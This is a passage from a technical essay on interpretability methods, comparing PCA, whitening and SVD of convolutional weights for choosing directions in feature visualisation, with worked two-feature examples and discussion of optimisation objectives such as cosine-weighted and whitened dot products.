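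PCA also depends on the scale of each channel. Rescaling a channel by a positive factor doesn't change a ReLU network's output if the next layer's weights compensate. But doubling a channel's activations quadruples its variance and shifts the principal components towards it, so PCA can give different directions for two networks that behave identically.

Dividing each column by its standard deviation before the SVD removes this dependence. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, prefer standardised variables for this reason. However, standardising gives a channel that rarely fires as much weight as one that fires all the time. Jolliffe and Cadima add that standardised data often require more components to account for the same share of variance. A direction $v$ computed from standardised data also needs converting before use. The weight of channel $j$ in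 the visualisation target is $v_j/\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is that channel's standard deviation.

### How many directions to look at

The SVD returns as many directions as there are channels, and researchers' time usually limits how many they can study. Dey and colleagues needed about two minutes to interpret each direction, so the 512 directions of layer 4c would take about 17 hours.

A common rule is to keep enough components to account for a fixed share of the total variance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common but subjective choice. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) give evidence against relying on this rule for neural networks. They used a ResNet-18 that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes with 92.5% accuracy. At each of its eight residual blocks, they standardised the activations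 and trained simple classifiers on only the first $d$ principal components, raising $d$ step by step to see how many components the classifiers needed.

In the second half of the network, components holding only 20% to 40% of the variance were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. After block 5, this took two or three components. A 70% rule would keep many directions in these later blocks that contribute little to telling the classes apart. One of the classifiers was a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a linear boundary. In the earlier blocks, its accuracy kept rising as Harley and colleagues added components, up to the full set. The low-variance directions in those blocks therefore carried information about the classes that a cut-off would have discarded.

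The study covers only ten classes and one small network, and a direction that helps a classifier may not give an interpretable image. Still, its result is a good reason to look at a few low-variance directions before dismissing the rest. The first ten principal components are the same whether the cut-off is ten or a hundred.

### Arbitrary signs and unstable directions

If $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, so is $-v$, with the same variance. The sign that the software returns is arbitrary, and Kessy and colleagues note that different programs often return different signs. This is a minor nuisance in most statistical work, but in feature visualisation, maximising $h \cdot v$ and maximising $-h \cdot v$ give two different images, and neither represents the component better. It is sensible to make both images, and to fix a sign convention before comparing runs, such as making the entry with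 the largest absolute value in each direction positive.

Nearly equal variances cause a more serious problem. If two variances are exactly equal, every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is uncorrelated, and the SVD returns an arbitrary pair. If they are almost equal, sampling error determines which pair it returns. Suppose the true variances of two channels are 1.01 and 0.99 and their true covariance is zero, so that the principal components are the channels themselves. With 10,000 photographs, the estimated covariance could easily be off by 0.01, which would turn both directions by 22.5 degrees. If the true variances were 1.6 and 0.4, the same error would turn them by only half a degree.

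In a layer with hundreds of channels, many of the later components are likely to have similar variances, which can make their directions unstable. One way to check stability is to split the photographs into two halves, compute the directions separately for each half, and take the dot product of each direction with its counterpart. A value near 1 or −1 means the direction is stable. If two neighbouring directions change between the halves but span the same plane, the data determine the plane but not the directions within it, and there is little reason to interpret an image of either direction.

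### A worked example with two features

Even a perfectly stable principal component need not correspond to a feature. Suppose a layer with two channels represents two features, fur and wheels. Their strengths, $f_1$ for fur and $f_2$ for wheels, are uncorrelated and have unit variance, measured as departures from their averages. Fur lies along $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and wheels along $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the centred activation vector is

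$$h = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 = (f_1 + 0.6 f_2,\; 0.8 f_2).$$

Channel 1 mixes the features, but channel 2 responds only to wheels. The two feature directions are 53 degrees apart.

Because the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the covariance matrix is the sum of one term for each:

$$\Sigma = a_1a_1^T + a_2a_2^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

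The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, 2, and multiply to the determinant, 1.36 × 0.64 − 0.48² = 0.64. So they solve $\lambda^2 - 2\lambda + 0.64 = 0$, which gives $\lambda = 1 \pm 0.6$, or 1.6 and 0.4. For the eigenvalue 1.6, the equation $(1.36 - 1.6)x + 0.48y = 0$ gives $y = x/2$, and scaling to length 1 gives $v_1 = (0.894, 0.447)$. The second direction is perpendicular to $v_1$, so $v_2 = (0.447, -0.894)$.

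The dot product of each direction with $a_1$ and $a_2$ measures its response to the two features.

| Direction | Response to fur | Response to wheels | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.36 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| First component, $v_1$ | 0.894 | 0.894 | 1.6 |
| Second component, $v_2$ | 0.447 | −0.447 | 0.4 |

Decorrelation has replaced one mixed channel and one clean channel with two mixed directions. The first responds equally to fur and wheels, and the second responds to them with opposite signs. An image for the first would probably contain both, and a viewer might conclude that the network treats them as a single feature. The second would show fur without wheels at one end and wheels without fur at the other.

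The two components are uncorrelated because their mixtures cancel. Their coordinates are $0.894(f_1 + f_2)$ and $0.447(f_1 - f_2)$, so their covariance is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_1 + f_2,\, f_1 - f_2) = \mathrm{Var}(f_1) - \mathrm{Var}(f_2) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Zero covariance between two directions therefore does not show that each one carries a single feature. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact covariance matrix.

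### Whitening

Whitening goes one step further than PCA by rescaling the uncorrelated coordinates to unit variance. We look for a matrix $W$ such that the new vector $z = Wh$ has the identity matrix as its covariance:

$$W \Sigma W^T = I.$$

Multiplying by $W$ on the right gives $W\Sigma W^TW = W$, and since $W$ is invertible, it follows that

$$W^TW = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

Kessy and colleagues stress that this condition does not determine $W$ uniquely. Infinitely many matrices whiten the same data, because if $W$ satisfies the condition, so does $QW$ for any rotation $Q$: $(QW)^T(QW) = W^TQ^TQW = W^TW$.

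The covariance matrix has the eigendecomposition $\Sigma = V\Lambda V^T$, where the diagonal of $\Lambda$ contains the variances of the principal components. PCA whitening uses $W = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^T$, which divides each principal-component coordinate by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase component analysis") uses $W = V\Lambda^{-1/2}V^T$, which does the same and then rotates the result back into the channel basis. Kessy and colleagues prove that, of all whitenings, ZCA changes the data least, as measured by squared distance, while PCA whitening concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few coordinates.

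For fur and wheels, PCA whitening gives the coordinates $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt2$, which are as mixed as before. ZCA whitening gives $0.95f_1 + 0.32f_2$ and $-0.32f_1 + 0.95f_2$, which come much closer to separating the features. A third rotation gives exactly $f_1$ and $f_2$. All three pairs have zero covariance and unit variance, so we cannot use the covariance matrix to choose among them.

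In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of whitening method can matter in practice, although they whitened input images rather than activations. They trained classifiers to distinguish simple shapes on backgrounds of correlated noise, then tested whether 16 methods of scoring pixel importance picked out the shapes. Whitening helped in many cases, but ZCA whitening, which they call sphering, helped more than Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order. Both remove all the correlations, so the difference must come from the rotation. However, the test scores explanations pixel by pixel, which favours whitening methods that stay close to the original pixels, so it does not show that ZCA is the best whitening for finding features.

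Whitening can also enter feature visualisation through the objective. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the activation atlases, replaces $h \cdot v$ with $h \cdot (\Sigma^{-1}v)$, except that its matrix comes from uncentred activations. The formula follows from taking the dot product after whitening both vectors:

$$(Wh)\cdot(Wv) = h^TW^TWv = h^T\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

The rotation cancels, so every choice of whitening gives the same objective. For a principal component, $\Sigma^{-1}v_i = v_i/\lambda_i$, which points the same way as $v_i$, so whitening the objective with a centred covariance matrix does not change which image is best. For other directions, it can change the image considerably.

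*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that whitening can improve the images, but its authors did not fully understand why. The two-feature example suggests one possible reason. Suppose we already know that fur lies along $a_1$. The ordinary objective, $h \cdot a_1 = f_1 + 0.6f_2$, also rewards an image for containing wheels. The whitened one uses

$$\Sigma^{-1}a_1 = (1, -0.75), \qquad h \cdot (1, -0.75) = f_1 + 0.6f_2 - 0.6f_2 = f_1,$$

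and rewards only fur. The same calculation works whenever the features are uncorrelated and their directions are linearly independent. But it needs the feature's direction as an input, and whitening does not supply it.

Whitening also amplifies directions that hardly vary. It multiplies a direction with variance 0.0001 by 100, including any noise, and a channel that never fires makes $\Sigma$ impossible to invert. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), which uses whitening to improve code search, adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to every eigenvalue before taking the inverse square root. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the factor of 100 falls to about 10, while a direction with variance 1 is scaled almost the same as before.

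### When principal components recover the features

The ambiguity in whitening extends to every method that uses only covariances. If $h = Mf$, where the columns of $M$ are the feature directions and the features in $f$ are uncorrelated with unit variance, then $\Sigma = MM^T$. For any rotation matrix $Q$, the rotated features $f' = Qf$ and directions $M' = MQ^T$ give the same activations, since $M'f' = MQ^TQf = Mf$. The new features are also uncorrelated with unit variance, and $M'M'^T = MM^T$, so the covariance matrix cannot distinguish the real features from their rotated mixtures. To distinguish them, independent component analysis and learned dictionaries use further properties of the activations, such as statistical independence or sparsity. Whitening can still be a useful first step for such methods, and *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) applies it before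 training sparse autoencoders, which are one kind of learned dictionary.

PCA resolves the ambiguity by insisting on orthogonal directions, and it finds the features if they happen to be orthogonal too. Suppose uncorrelated features with variances $\sigma_i^2$ lie along orthogonal unit vectors $a_i$. Then

$$\Sigma = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, a_i a_i^T, \qquad \Sigma a_j = \sigma_j^2 a_j,$$

so each feature direction is an eigenvector. If the variances are all different, there are no other eigenvectors apart from changes of length and sign, and the principal components are the features.

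PCA needs all of these conditions to recover the feature directions. If the features are orthogonal but have equal variances, the activations have the same variance in every direction that combines them, so PCA cannot separate them. If the variances differ but the features are not orthogonal, the components can only approximate the feature directions. For example, raising the variance of fur from 1 to 4 brings the first component to within 7 degrees of $a_1$, but the second must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 44 degrees from $a_2$.

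Correlated features are a problem for PCA even when they are orthogonal. Suppose channel A detects wheels and channel B detects car windows, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, as in the four-vector table. The channels are then already the right directions, but PCA replaces them with "wheels and windows" and "wheels without windows", because it removes all correlations, including those between things that occur together in the world.

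In superposition, the features outnumber the channels, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. If the three colour directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and their strengths are uncorrelated with unit variance, the covariance matrix of the activations is 1.5 times the identity. Every direction in the plane then has the same variance, so PCA cannot distinguish the colour directions from any others.

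Dey and colleagues tested PCA on a layer whose properties they knew in advance. They built 28 filters that detect stripes and differ in frequency, angle and phase (the order of dark and light), collected activations and made images for points along each component. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they computed three components or six. They suggest that this may be because PCA's components must be orthogonal. In the first layer of GoogLeNet, 16 principal components covered five of the seven properties that the researchers expected from earlier studies of its channels, but missed the frequency of the stripes and the contrast between green and red. In the second layer, the components covered six of the seven.

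These results agree with the algebra but support it only weakly. The researchers judged the images by eye, knew what they were looking for and acknowledge the danger of confirmation bias. Angle and frequency are also not features in the sense of the two-feature example, where a feature makes one fixed activation pattern stronger or weaker. Changing the angle of a striped pattern changes which filters respond to it.

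## Computing directions from the weights instead

SVD works on any matrix, so a researcher can also apply it to a layer's weights without running any photographs through the network. Unlike principal components, the resulting directions show which patterns the layer amplifies most, whether or not those patterns occur often.

### Turning filters into a matrix

The weights of a convolutional layer form a block of numbers with four axes. There are $d$ filters, one per output channel, and each filter covers $c$ input channels and a window of $k \times k$ positions. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, flatten each filter into a row of $ck^2$ numbers, which gives a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $ck^2$ columns. They flatten the layer's input in the same way. If $p$ is the patch of input under the filters at one position, written as a list of $ck^2$ numbers,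 the layer's output there before the ReLU is

$$h = Wp + b,$$

where $b$ holds one constant (the bias) per channel. In the last layers of VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, 512 filters of 3 × 3 positions cover 512 input channels, so $W$ is a 512 × 4,608 matrix.

Its decomposition $W = USV^T$ pairs patterns in the input with directions in the output:

$$W v_i = s_i u_i.$$

The right singular vector $v_i$ has $ck^2$ entries and describes a pattern in the input patch. The left singular vector $u_i$ has one entry per output channel, so it is a direction in the layer's activation space. The singular value $s_i$ is the gain. If the input patch equals $v_i$, the output without the bias points along $u_i$ and has length $s_i$.

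One could also write the convolution as one large matrix that acts on the entire input and repeats every filter at every position. For the first layer of VGG-16, that matrix has about 151,000 singular values, whereas the flattened filters have 27. Praggastis and colleagues compared the two using an earlier measure that predicts a network's test accuracy from the distribution of its singular values. In three families of image classifiers, the measure fit accuracy closely when computed from the flattened filters ($r^2$ between 0.81 and 0.99), but hardly at all when computed from the large matrix (at most 0.12). This is a good reason to prefer the flattened filters as a record of what training has changed. But the test used only the singular values, so it provides no evidence that people can interpret the singular vectors.

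The method needs a single weight matrix, which not every layer has. Layer 4c of GoogLeNet joins the outputs of four parallel convolutions with 128, 256, 64 and 64 filters. Each convolution has its own matrix, so SVD of the weights cannot find a direction that mixes channels from different convolutions, although SVD of the activations can.

### How gains relate to variances

Let $\Sigma$ now be the covariance matrix of the input patches. The bias is constant and doesn't affect covariances, so the covariance matrix of the output before the ReLU is

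$$\mathrm{Cov}(h) = W \Sigma W^T.$$

Since $u_i^T W = s_i v_i^T$, the covariance between the outputs along two left singular vectors is

$$u_i^T W \Sigma W^T u_j = s_i s_j\, v_i^T \Sigma v_j.$$

If the input is white, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so $v_i^T \Sigma v_j = v_i^T v_j = 0$ for different $i$ and $j$. The left singular vectors are then decorrelated directions with variances $s_i^2$, as if we had run PCA on the outputs. If the input is not white, these directions are usually correlated, unless the right singular vectors are eigenvectors of $\Sigma$.

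Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels the gains, so the outputs along $u_i$ and $u_j$ are exactly as correlated as the inputs along $v_i$ and $v_j$. In real patches, neighbouring positions tend to look alike and many channels are active together. The patches are therefore far from white, and there is no reason to expect these correlations to be zero.

The order of the directions can change too. Suppose a layer has a gain of 3 for one pattern and 1 for another, but the first pattern has a variance of 0.01 across photographs and the second has a variance of 1. The output variances are $9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$. SVD of the weights ranks the first pattern higher, while PCA ranks the second higher.

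Computing directions from the weights avoids the need to collect activations and removes the sampling error that makes some principal components unstable. It also works when the training images are unavailable. However, the weights alone contain no information about which inputs occur. This matters for feature visualisation because gradient ascent can construct an image for a pattern that the weights amplify strongly but that no photograph contains.

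Like PCA, the decomposition depends on the scale of each channel, even where rescaling doesn't change the network's behaviour. If batch normalisation follows the convolution, it makes sense to multiply each row of $W$ by that channel's normalisation factor first. Otherwise the singular values omit the scaling that normalisation applies before the output reaches the rest of the network.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) measured how closely weight directions match data directions in three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. For each right singular vector of a weight matrix, they took the largest dot product with any eigenvector of the covariance matrix of that layer's inputs. In one BERT matrix with 768-dimensional inputs, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for the directions with the largest and smallest singular values, compared with about 0.12 for random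 directions. It was much lower in the middle of the range, where the singular values looked like those of a random matrix. In one type of attention matrix, the overlap was negligible across the whole range.

Training therefore brings some weight directions closer to the data. But two directions with an overlap of 0.5 are still 60 degrees apart, so even these singular vectors can be poor substitutes for principal components. The measurements also come from text models, so they may not hold for image classifiers.

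### Singular directions in image classifiers

Praggastis and colleagues applied the method to a small convolutional network for MNIST and to VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 in one case and ImageNet in the other. To visualise direction $i$ in a layer, they looked for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\sum_j s_i\, v_i \cdot p_j(x),$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the layer's input patch at position $j$. They also made images for groups of directions by maximising a weighted sum of these objectives.

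Descriptions of the method differ on which singular vectors it uses. Davis Brown, one of the paper's authors, wrote in an online comment that they project the layer's input onto the right singular vectors. The group's project report, *DeepDataProfiler* (2022), describes projecting the output onto the left ones. Both are correct, and *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* gives both forms of the objective, because

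$$s_i\, v_i \cdot p = u_i \cdot (Wp).$$

The bias doesn't affect which image is best. But the two forms agree only before the ReLU, so projecting post-ReLU activations onto $u_i$ gives a different target.

The researchers acknowledge that summing over all positions can lead the search to spread a weak pattern across the whole image, whereas in a photograph the same pattern might be strong in one place. They therefore also looked at the photographs with the highest signals and at maps of where the signal was strong in each one.

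A layer with 512 singular directions has too many to study by hand, so they used hypergraphs, graphs whose edges can join any number of nodes, to choose which directions to study. For each image, they averaged the signal along each direction over all positions. A direction counted as significant for the image if this average exceeded a high threshold, such as the 85th percentile of all signals in the layer. It counted as significant for a class if it was significant for enough of the class's images, 75% in most of their examples. Each class then became an edge joining all the directions significant for it.

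The researchers also grouped directions that are significant for exactly the same classes. They ranked one group as more general than another if it covered all of the other group's classes and at least one more. Directions that are significant for one class but not for a similar one are natural candidates for visualisation, since they may show how the network distinguishes between the two. Grouping the directions requires labelled images, although computing them does not require a dataset.

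In the second convolutional layer of the MNIST network, ten directions passed the test and formed four groups. The group containing the highest-gain direction was significant for all ten digits. Images were more recognisable in the next layer, where the two highest-gain directions were associated with shapes such as an S-curve and a figure eight. In the seventh convolutional layer of the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, images for directions linked to living things had softer edges than images for directions linked to vehicles. The images from the ImageNet network were clearer and tended to be easier to interpret.

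*DeepDataProfiler* also describes a network that infers from microscope images how a nuclear material was produced. One singular direction helped to distinguish one production route, and its positive signals fell on the empty space in the images rather than on the material. The researchers warned that this cue would fail on real samples, which are likely to be more spread out than those in the dataset. Finding such a cue is useful even if the direction is not the best way to describe the layer.

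These are selected examples, however. The paper doesn't report how many singular directions people could interpret, and it includes no blind comparison with channels from the same layers. Brown's impression was that singular directions were "at times more interpretable" than neurons, a modest claim that is hard to check without such a comparison.

### Why the strongest direction may not be the most informative

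Brown also reported that the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In the VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, it tended to encode something like the texture of fur or hair, which many classes share. He gave four examples, from the 7th, 10th, 11th and 13th convolutional layers.

A likely explanation is that high gain or high variance often marks what is common rather than what is distinctive. This is easiest to calculate for variance. Suppose a pattern has strength 1 in a fraction $q$ of images and 0 in the rest. Its variance is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a pattern in half of the images and about 0.001 for a pattern in one in a thousand. Even if the rare pattern identified its class perfectly, it would have to be about 16 times as strong to have the same variance.

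Gains are not variances, but training may similarly give common patterns larger gains. According to *DeepDataProfiler*, 398 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals. A fur detector can help with a large share of these, so far more training images push its weights in a consistent direction than would do so for a pattern that matters to a single class. The top direction in the MNIST layer, which was significant for every digit, fits this explanation. The top direction may also partly follow the overall level of activity. After a ReLU, a layer's inputs are never negative, so an input pattern with only positive entries gives a signal of at least zero for every image.

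*Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) reports a possibly related finding. Meller and Berkouk flattened the filters in the same way and measured how closely the left singular vectors of one layer match the right singular vectors of the next. In VGG networks, they found one dominant connection running through several deep layers. This connection could carry a common pattern, such as fur, from layer to layer, but the measure uses only weights, so it can't show what the pattern looks like.

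This doesn't mean that researchers should skip the top direction, or that directions further down the list matter less. Meller and Berkouk removed the weakly connected low-gain directions from a small fully connected MNIST network, and its accuracy changed by no more than about 1%. But in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, Staats and colleagues found that removing small singular values after fine-tuning significantly reduced performance. A singular value measures how much a layer amplifies a pattern, and later layers may still depend on a pattern with low gain.

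### Reading weight directions as words

Brown's comment was a reply to a 2022 analysis of the language model GPT-2 by two researchers who also applied SVD to weight matrices. Instead of synthesising images, they multiplied each singular vector by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its internal state into a score for each word or word fragment, then read the highest-scoring words. Many lists had a clear theme, and some directions had words for fire at one end and ice at the other. They used GPT-3 to label the lists automatically, and it gave a theme for roughly 70% to 80% of the directions they tested, though they warned that it tended to label themes that weren't there. The first direction usually listed only very common or very rare words, much as the top direction in VGG-16 encoded fur. Commenters objected that directions with nearly equal singular values are unstable and that SVD returns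 too few directions for a model in superposition. Both objections also apply to PCA. Another commenter pointed out that SVD of a simple table of how often words occur in documents also gives directions with clear themes, so a readable list of words is weak evidence that the model uses that direction as a unit.

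## Optimising an image for a channel, a spatial neuron or a direction

To produce an image from a direction, whether a channel, a principal component or a singular vector, the researcher also has to decide what quantity to maximise, at which positions, and in which image coordinates. These choices can change the image as much as the choice of basis does.

### One position or all of them

Let $h^{(p)}(x)$ be the activation vector that image $x$ produces at position $p$, and $h^{(p)}_k(x)$ its entry for channel $k$. The channel objective is the average over all $P$ positions:

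$$f(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p h^{(p)}_k(x).$$

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective. Lucent is a software library that makes such images, and the *Native Objectives* section of its documentation explains that they tend to fill up with repetitions of a pattern. All positions share a filter, so a pattern that excites the channel in one place also excites it in another, and each further copy raises the average activation.

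The spatial neuron objective is $f(x) = h^{(p)}_k(x)$ for a single position, usually the centre. Optimising it tends to produce one instance of the pattern, inside the neuron's receptive field (the part of the image that can influence it). A 14 × 14 grid has no exact centre, so Lucent uses the lower right of the four middle positions.

Tiled images suit textures, but the repetition is easy to misread because an objective that covers a whole channel favours repetition whatever the channel has learned. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) found repetitive tiling in images for channels in the middle and deep layers of MobileNet, a small image classifier. They suggest that the tiling may help the network recognise things in different poses and sizes. Optimising an image for a single position in the same channel would be a simple way to check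 whether the tiling comes from the objective instead.

Averaging over positions causes another problem for directions that mix several channels. If $\bar h_k$ is the average of channel $k$ over all positions, then

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_p h^{(p)} \cdot v = \sum_k v_k \bar h_k,$$

so the channels contribute separately, and it doesn't matter whether they are active in the same place. Suppose $v$ gives equal weight to a wheel channel and a car-window channel. An image with wheels on the left and windows on the right scores the same as one with both patterns at half strength everywhere. The tiled image therefore can't show whether the two patterns belong together. With a single position, both have to fit into one receptive field, though one of them can still supply most of the score.

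*Feature Visualization* also lists the DeepDream objective, which needs no direction and maximises the sum of squared activations in a layer. Rotating the axes doesn't change a vector's length, so this sum is the same in every orthogonal basis. The objective can give an impression of the whole layer, but it doesn't help in choosing between bases.

### Size and angle

If $v$ has length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$, then $h \cdot v = \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta$. Gradient ascent can raise this dot product by turning $h$ towards $v$ or by making $h$ longer. An image that excites hundreds of channels can therefore have a large dot product even if its activation vector is poorly aligned with $v$.

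Cosine similarity removes the length:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

*Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) points out that this creates the opposite problem. An image that barely activates the layer can score perfectly if its few weak activations have the right proportions.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine:

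$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert)^n} = \lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert \cos^{n+1}\theta.$$

A larger $n$ gives more weight to the angle. The table compares four invented activation vectors.

| Activation vector | Dot product | Cosine | Product, $n = 1$ | Product, $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 10, 60° from $v$ | 5.0 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Length 8, 30° from $v$ | 6.9 | 0.87 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
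| Length 4, along $v$ | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Length 0.01, along $v$ | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The dot product ranks both long, misaligned vectors above the aligned vector of length 4. Cosine similarity gives the two aligned vectors the same score. With $n = 4$, the aligned vector of length 4 ranks first by a small margin. Hamblin and colleagues and the notebook *Simple Activation Atlas* both use this exponent.

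The formula needs care when the dot product is negative. With $n = 1$ the numerator is a square, so a vector pointing exactly away from $v$ scores as well as one pointing along it. With $n = 4$ the objective keeps the sign of the dot product, but it is almost flat near 90 degrees, so the search has little gradient to follow there. The notebook avoids both problems by keeping the cosine factor at 0.1 or above. When the factor would otherwise be lower, the search maximises the dot product alone. The notebook's factor divides by the length of $h$ but not by that of the target, so it is not quite a cosine. Omitting the target's length only rescales the objective and changes when the lower limit applies.

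These differences affect comparisons between channels and other directions. The cosine with channel $k$'s axis is $h_k / \lVert h \rVert$, which is highest when every other channel is zero, while the ordinary channel objective does not depend on the other channels. A researcher who uses mean activation for channels and cosine similarity for principal components therefore changes the objective as well as the basis. This is an easy mistake to make with software such as Lucent, which has separate functions for channels and directions. Its documentation doesn't give the formula for the direction objective, so users have to look in the code.

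### Targets taken from photographs

The target vector does not have to come from a basis. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the activation vector at each position in a single photograph as a target, which produces a grid of small pictures. Each picture shows roughly what the layer has detected in the corresponding part of the photograph. Making each picture's size proportional to the length of its vector restores the information about activation strength.

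The article compares this way of dividing a layer with the alternatives. A vector at one position merges all the concepts detected there, which are then hard to separate. A whole channel isolates one detector but loses track of where it fired. Single spatial neurons preserve both the detector and its position, but there are far too many of them to look at. The article therefore also groups positions and channels by matrix factorisation, which approximates the layer's activations with a few combined patterns. These groups are fewer and easier to understand, but they lose some information, and each photograph needs its own set.

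Explaining what a vector consists of still requires a basis. The article uses a "semantic dictionary", which lists the channels active at a position, strongest first, with a feature visualisation next to each. According to the article, the same display works in any basis. With principal components, some entries would be negative, so the dictionary would need two images per direction.

Activation atlases extend the idea from one photograph to a million. The method collects one activation vector per photograph and arranges the vectors on a flat map using UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors near one another. It then lays a grid over the map, averages the vectors in each cell and makes an image for each average. The notebook uses a 20 × 20 grid and leaves out cells with ten or fewer vectors.

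At layer 4c, the atlas has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit. The content often changes gradually between neighbouring cells, for example from water to beach to rocky cliffs. According to the article, a path that looks smooth on the map may not be smooth in the original activation space.

The averages show which combinations of channels are common, but not how to break those combinations down. The article acknowledges that an atlas loses the compositional structure of the activations and that a badly chosen cell size can hide features. The researchers also tried averaging within clusters from standard algorithms such as k-means, and judged the resulting images less interpretable. This was subjective, but it suggests that the grouping method matters even when the objective stays the same.

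The atlas also led to predictions about the network's behaviour. A cell associated with great white sharks looked partly like the red stitching on a baseball, and pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 photographs, produced the intended wrong answer in about two out of five cases. The researchers stress that not every picture in the atlas yields a patch that works.

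### The whitened objective

The atlas notebook can also whiten the dot product by using $h^T\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is computed from uncentred activations. If the activations are centred instead, with fur along $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and wheels along $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ as before, whitening reduces the score for wheels against target $a_1$ from 0.6 to zero.

The cancellation is not specific to these numbers. If the columns of an invertible matrix $M$ are the feature directions, then $\Sigma = MM^T$ and

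$$M^T\Sigma^{-1}M = M^T (M^T)^{-1} M^{-1} M = I.$$

The off-diagonal zeros mean that no feature contributes to another feature's objective. But this holds only if the target is a true feature direction, the features are uncorrelated, and there are no more features than channels.

Whitening can make the result worse when the target is not a feature direction. In the same example, channel 2 responds only to wheels, but wheels change the activations along $(0.6, 0.8)$, not along the channel's axis $(0, 1)$. Whitening turns this target into $\Sigma^{-1}(0,1)^T = (-0.75, 2.125)^T$.

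| Target | Objective | Credit for fur | Credit for wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur direction, $a_1$ | Plain | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fur direction, $a_1$ | Whitened | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | Plain | 0 | 0.8 |
| Channel 2 | Whitened | −0.75 | 1.25 |

Whitening removed the wheels from the image optimised for fur, but it also made the image for a previously clean channel mixed. Whitening the objective by default for every target would therefore be a mistake.

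Correlated features cause a different error. If fur and wheels had a correlation of 0.6, the whitened objective for $a_1$ would be $1.56f_1 - 0.94f_2$, which penalises wheels. In general, optimisation would suppress features that usually accompany the target, and the image might look less like any image in the dataset. In superposition, whitening may not help. For the three colour directions at 120 degrees, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, so the whitened and plain objectives agree and each colour still contributes −1/2 to the others.

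The notebook's uncentred matrix also changes the result. If fur and wheels are uncorrelated and each has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the whitened objective for fur has a weight of 0.67 on fur and −0.33 on wheels. The effect is small for sparse features. If two independent features have the same strength when present and each appears in 1% of patches, the unwanted weight is −1% of the intended one.

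Combining whitening with the cosine factor brings back some of the mixing. The notebook whitens the target but divides by the ordinary length of $h$, so it measures the angle between $h$ and $\Sigma^{-1}v$. For fur, in centred coordinates, that angle is smallest when $h$ points along $(1, -0.75)$, which means 0.6 units fewer wheels than average for every unit of fur. Whitening both vectors before computing the cosine would give $f_1/\sqrt{f_1^2 + f_2^2}$, which is highest when wheels are at their average. The notebook's version may still give better pictures, since nobody knows whether real features satisfy the conditions.

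### Directions with negative weights

A principal component needs an image for each end of its range, whereas a channel after a ReLU needs only one because its lowest value is zero. The image for $v$ should contain whatever activates the channels with positive weights and nothing that activates the others.

After a ReLU, the negative weights have limited influence, because a channel that has reached zero can't go lower and its weight no longer affects the search. Since no entry of $h$ is negative, the cosine between $h$ and $v$ can't exceed the length of $v$'s positive part. For the difference direction $d = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, this maximum is 0.71, so no activation vector is closer than 45 degrees to $d$. The closest vectors have channel A active and channel B at zero. If some image activates A without activating B, the images for $d$ and for channel A may look the same.

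Activations can be negative before the ReLU, so a search can also push a channel down. The teaching page *Learned Features* shows images for the highest and most negative pre-ReLU activations of unit 484 in GoogLeNet's layer 4d. Wheels give the highest activation, while the image for the negative end contains something that seems to have eyes. The negative image shows what suppresses the unit, but the ReLU sets negative activations to zero, so later layers don't receive the strength of that suppression. Presenting the image as a second feature that the unit passes on would be misleading.

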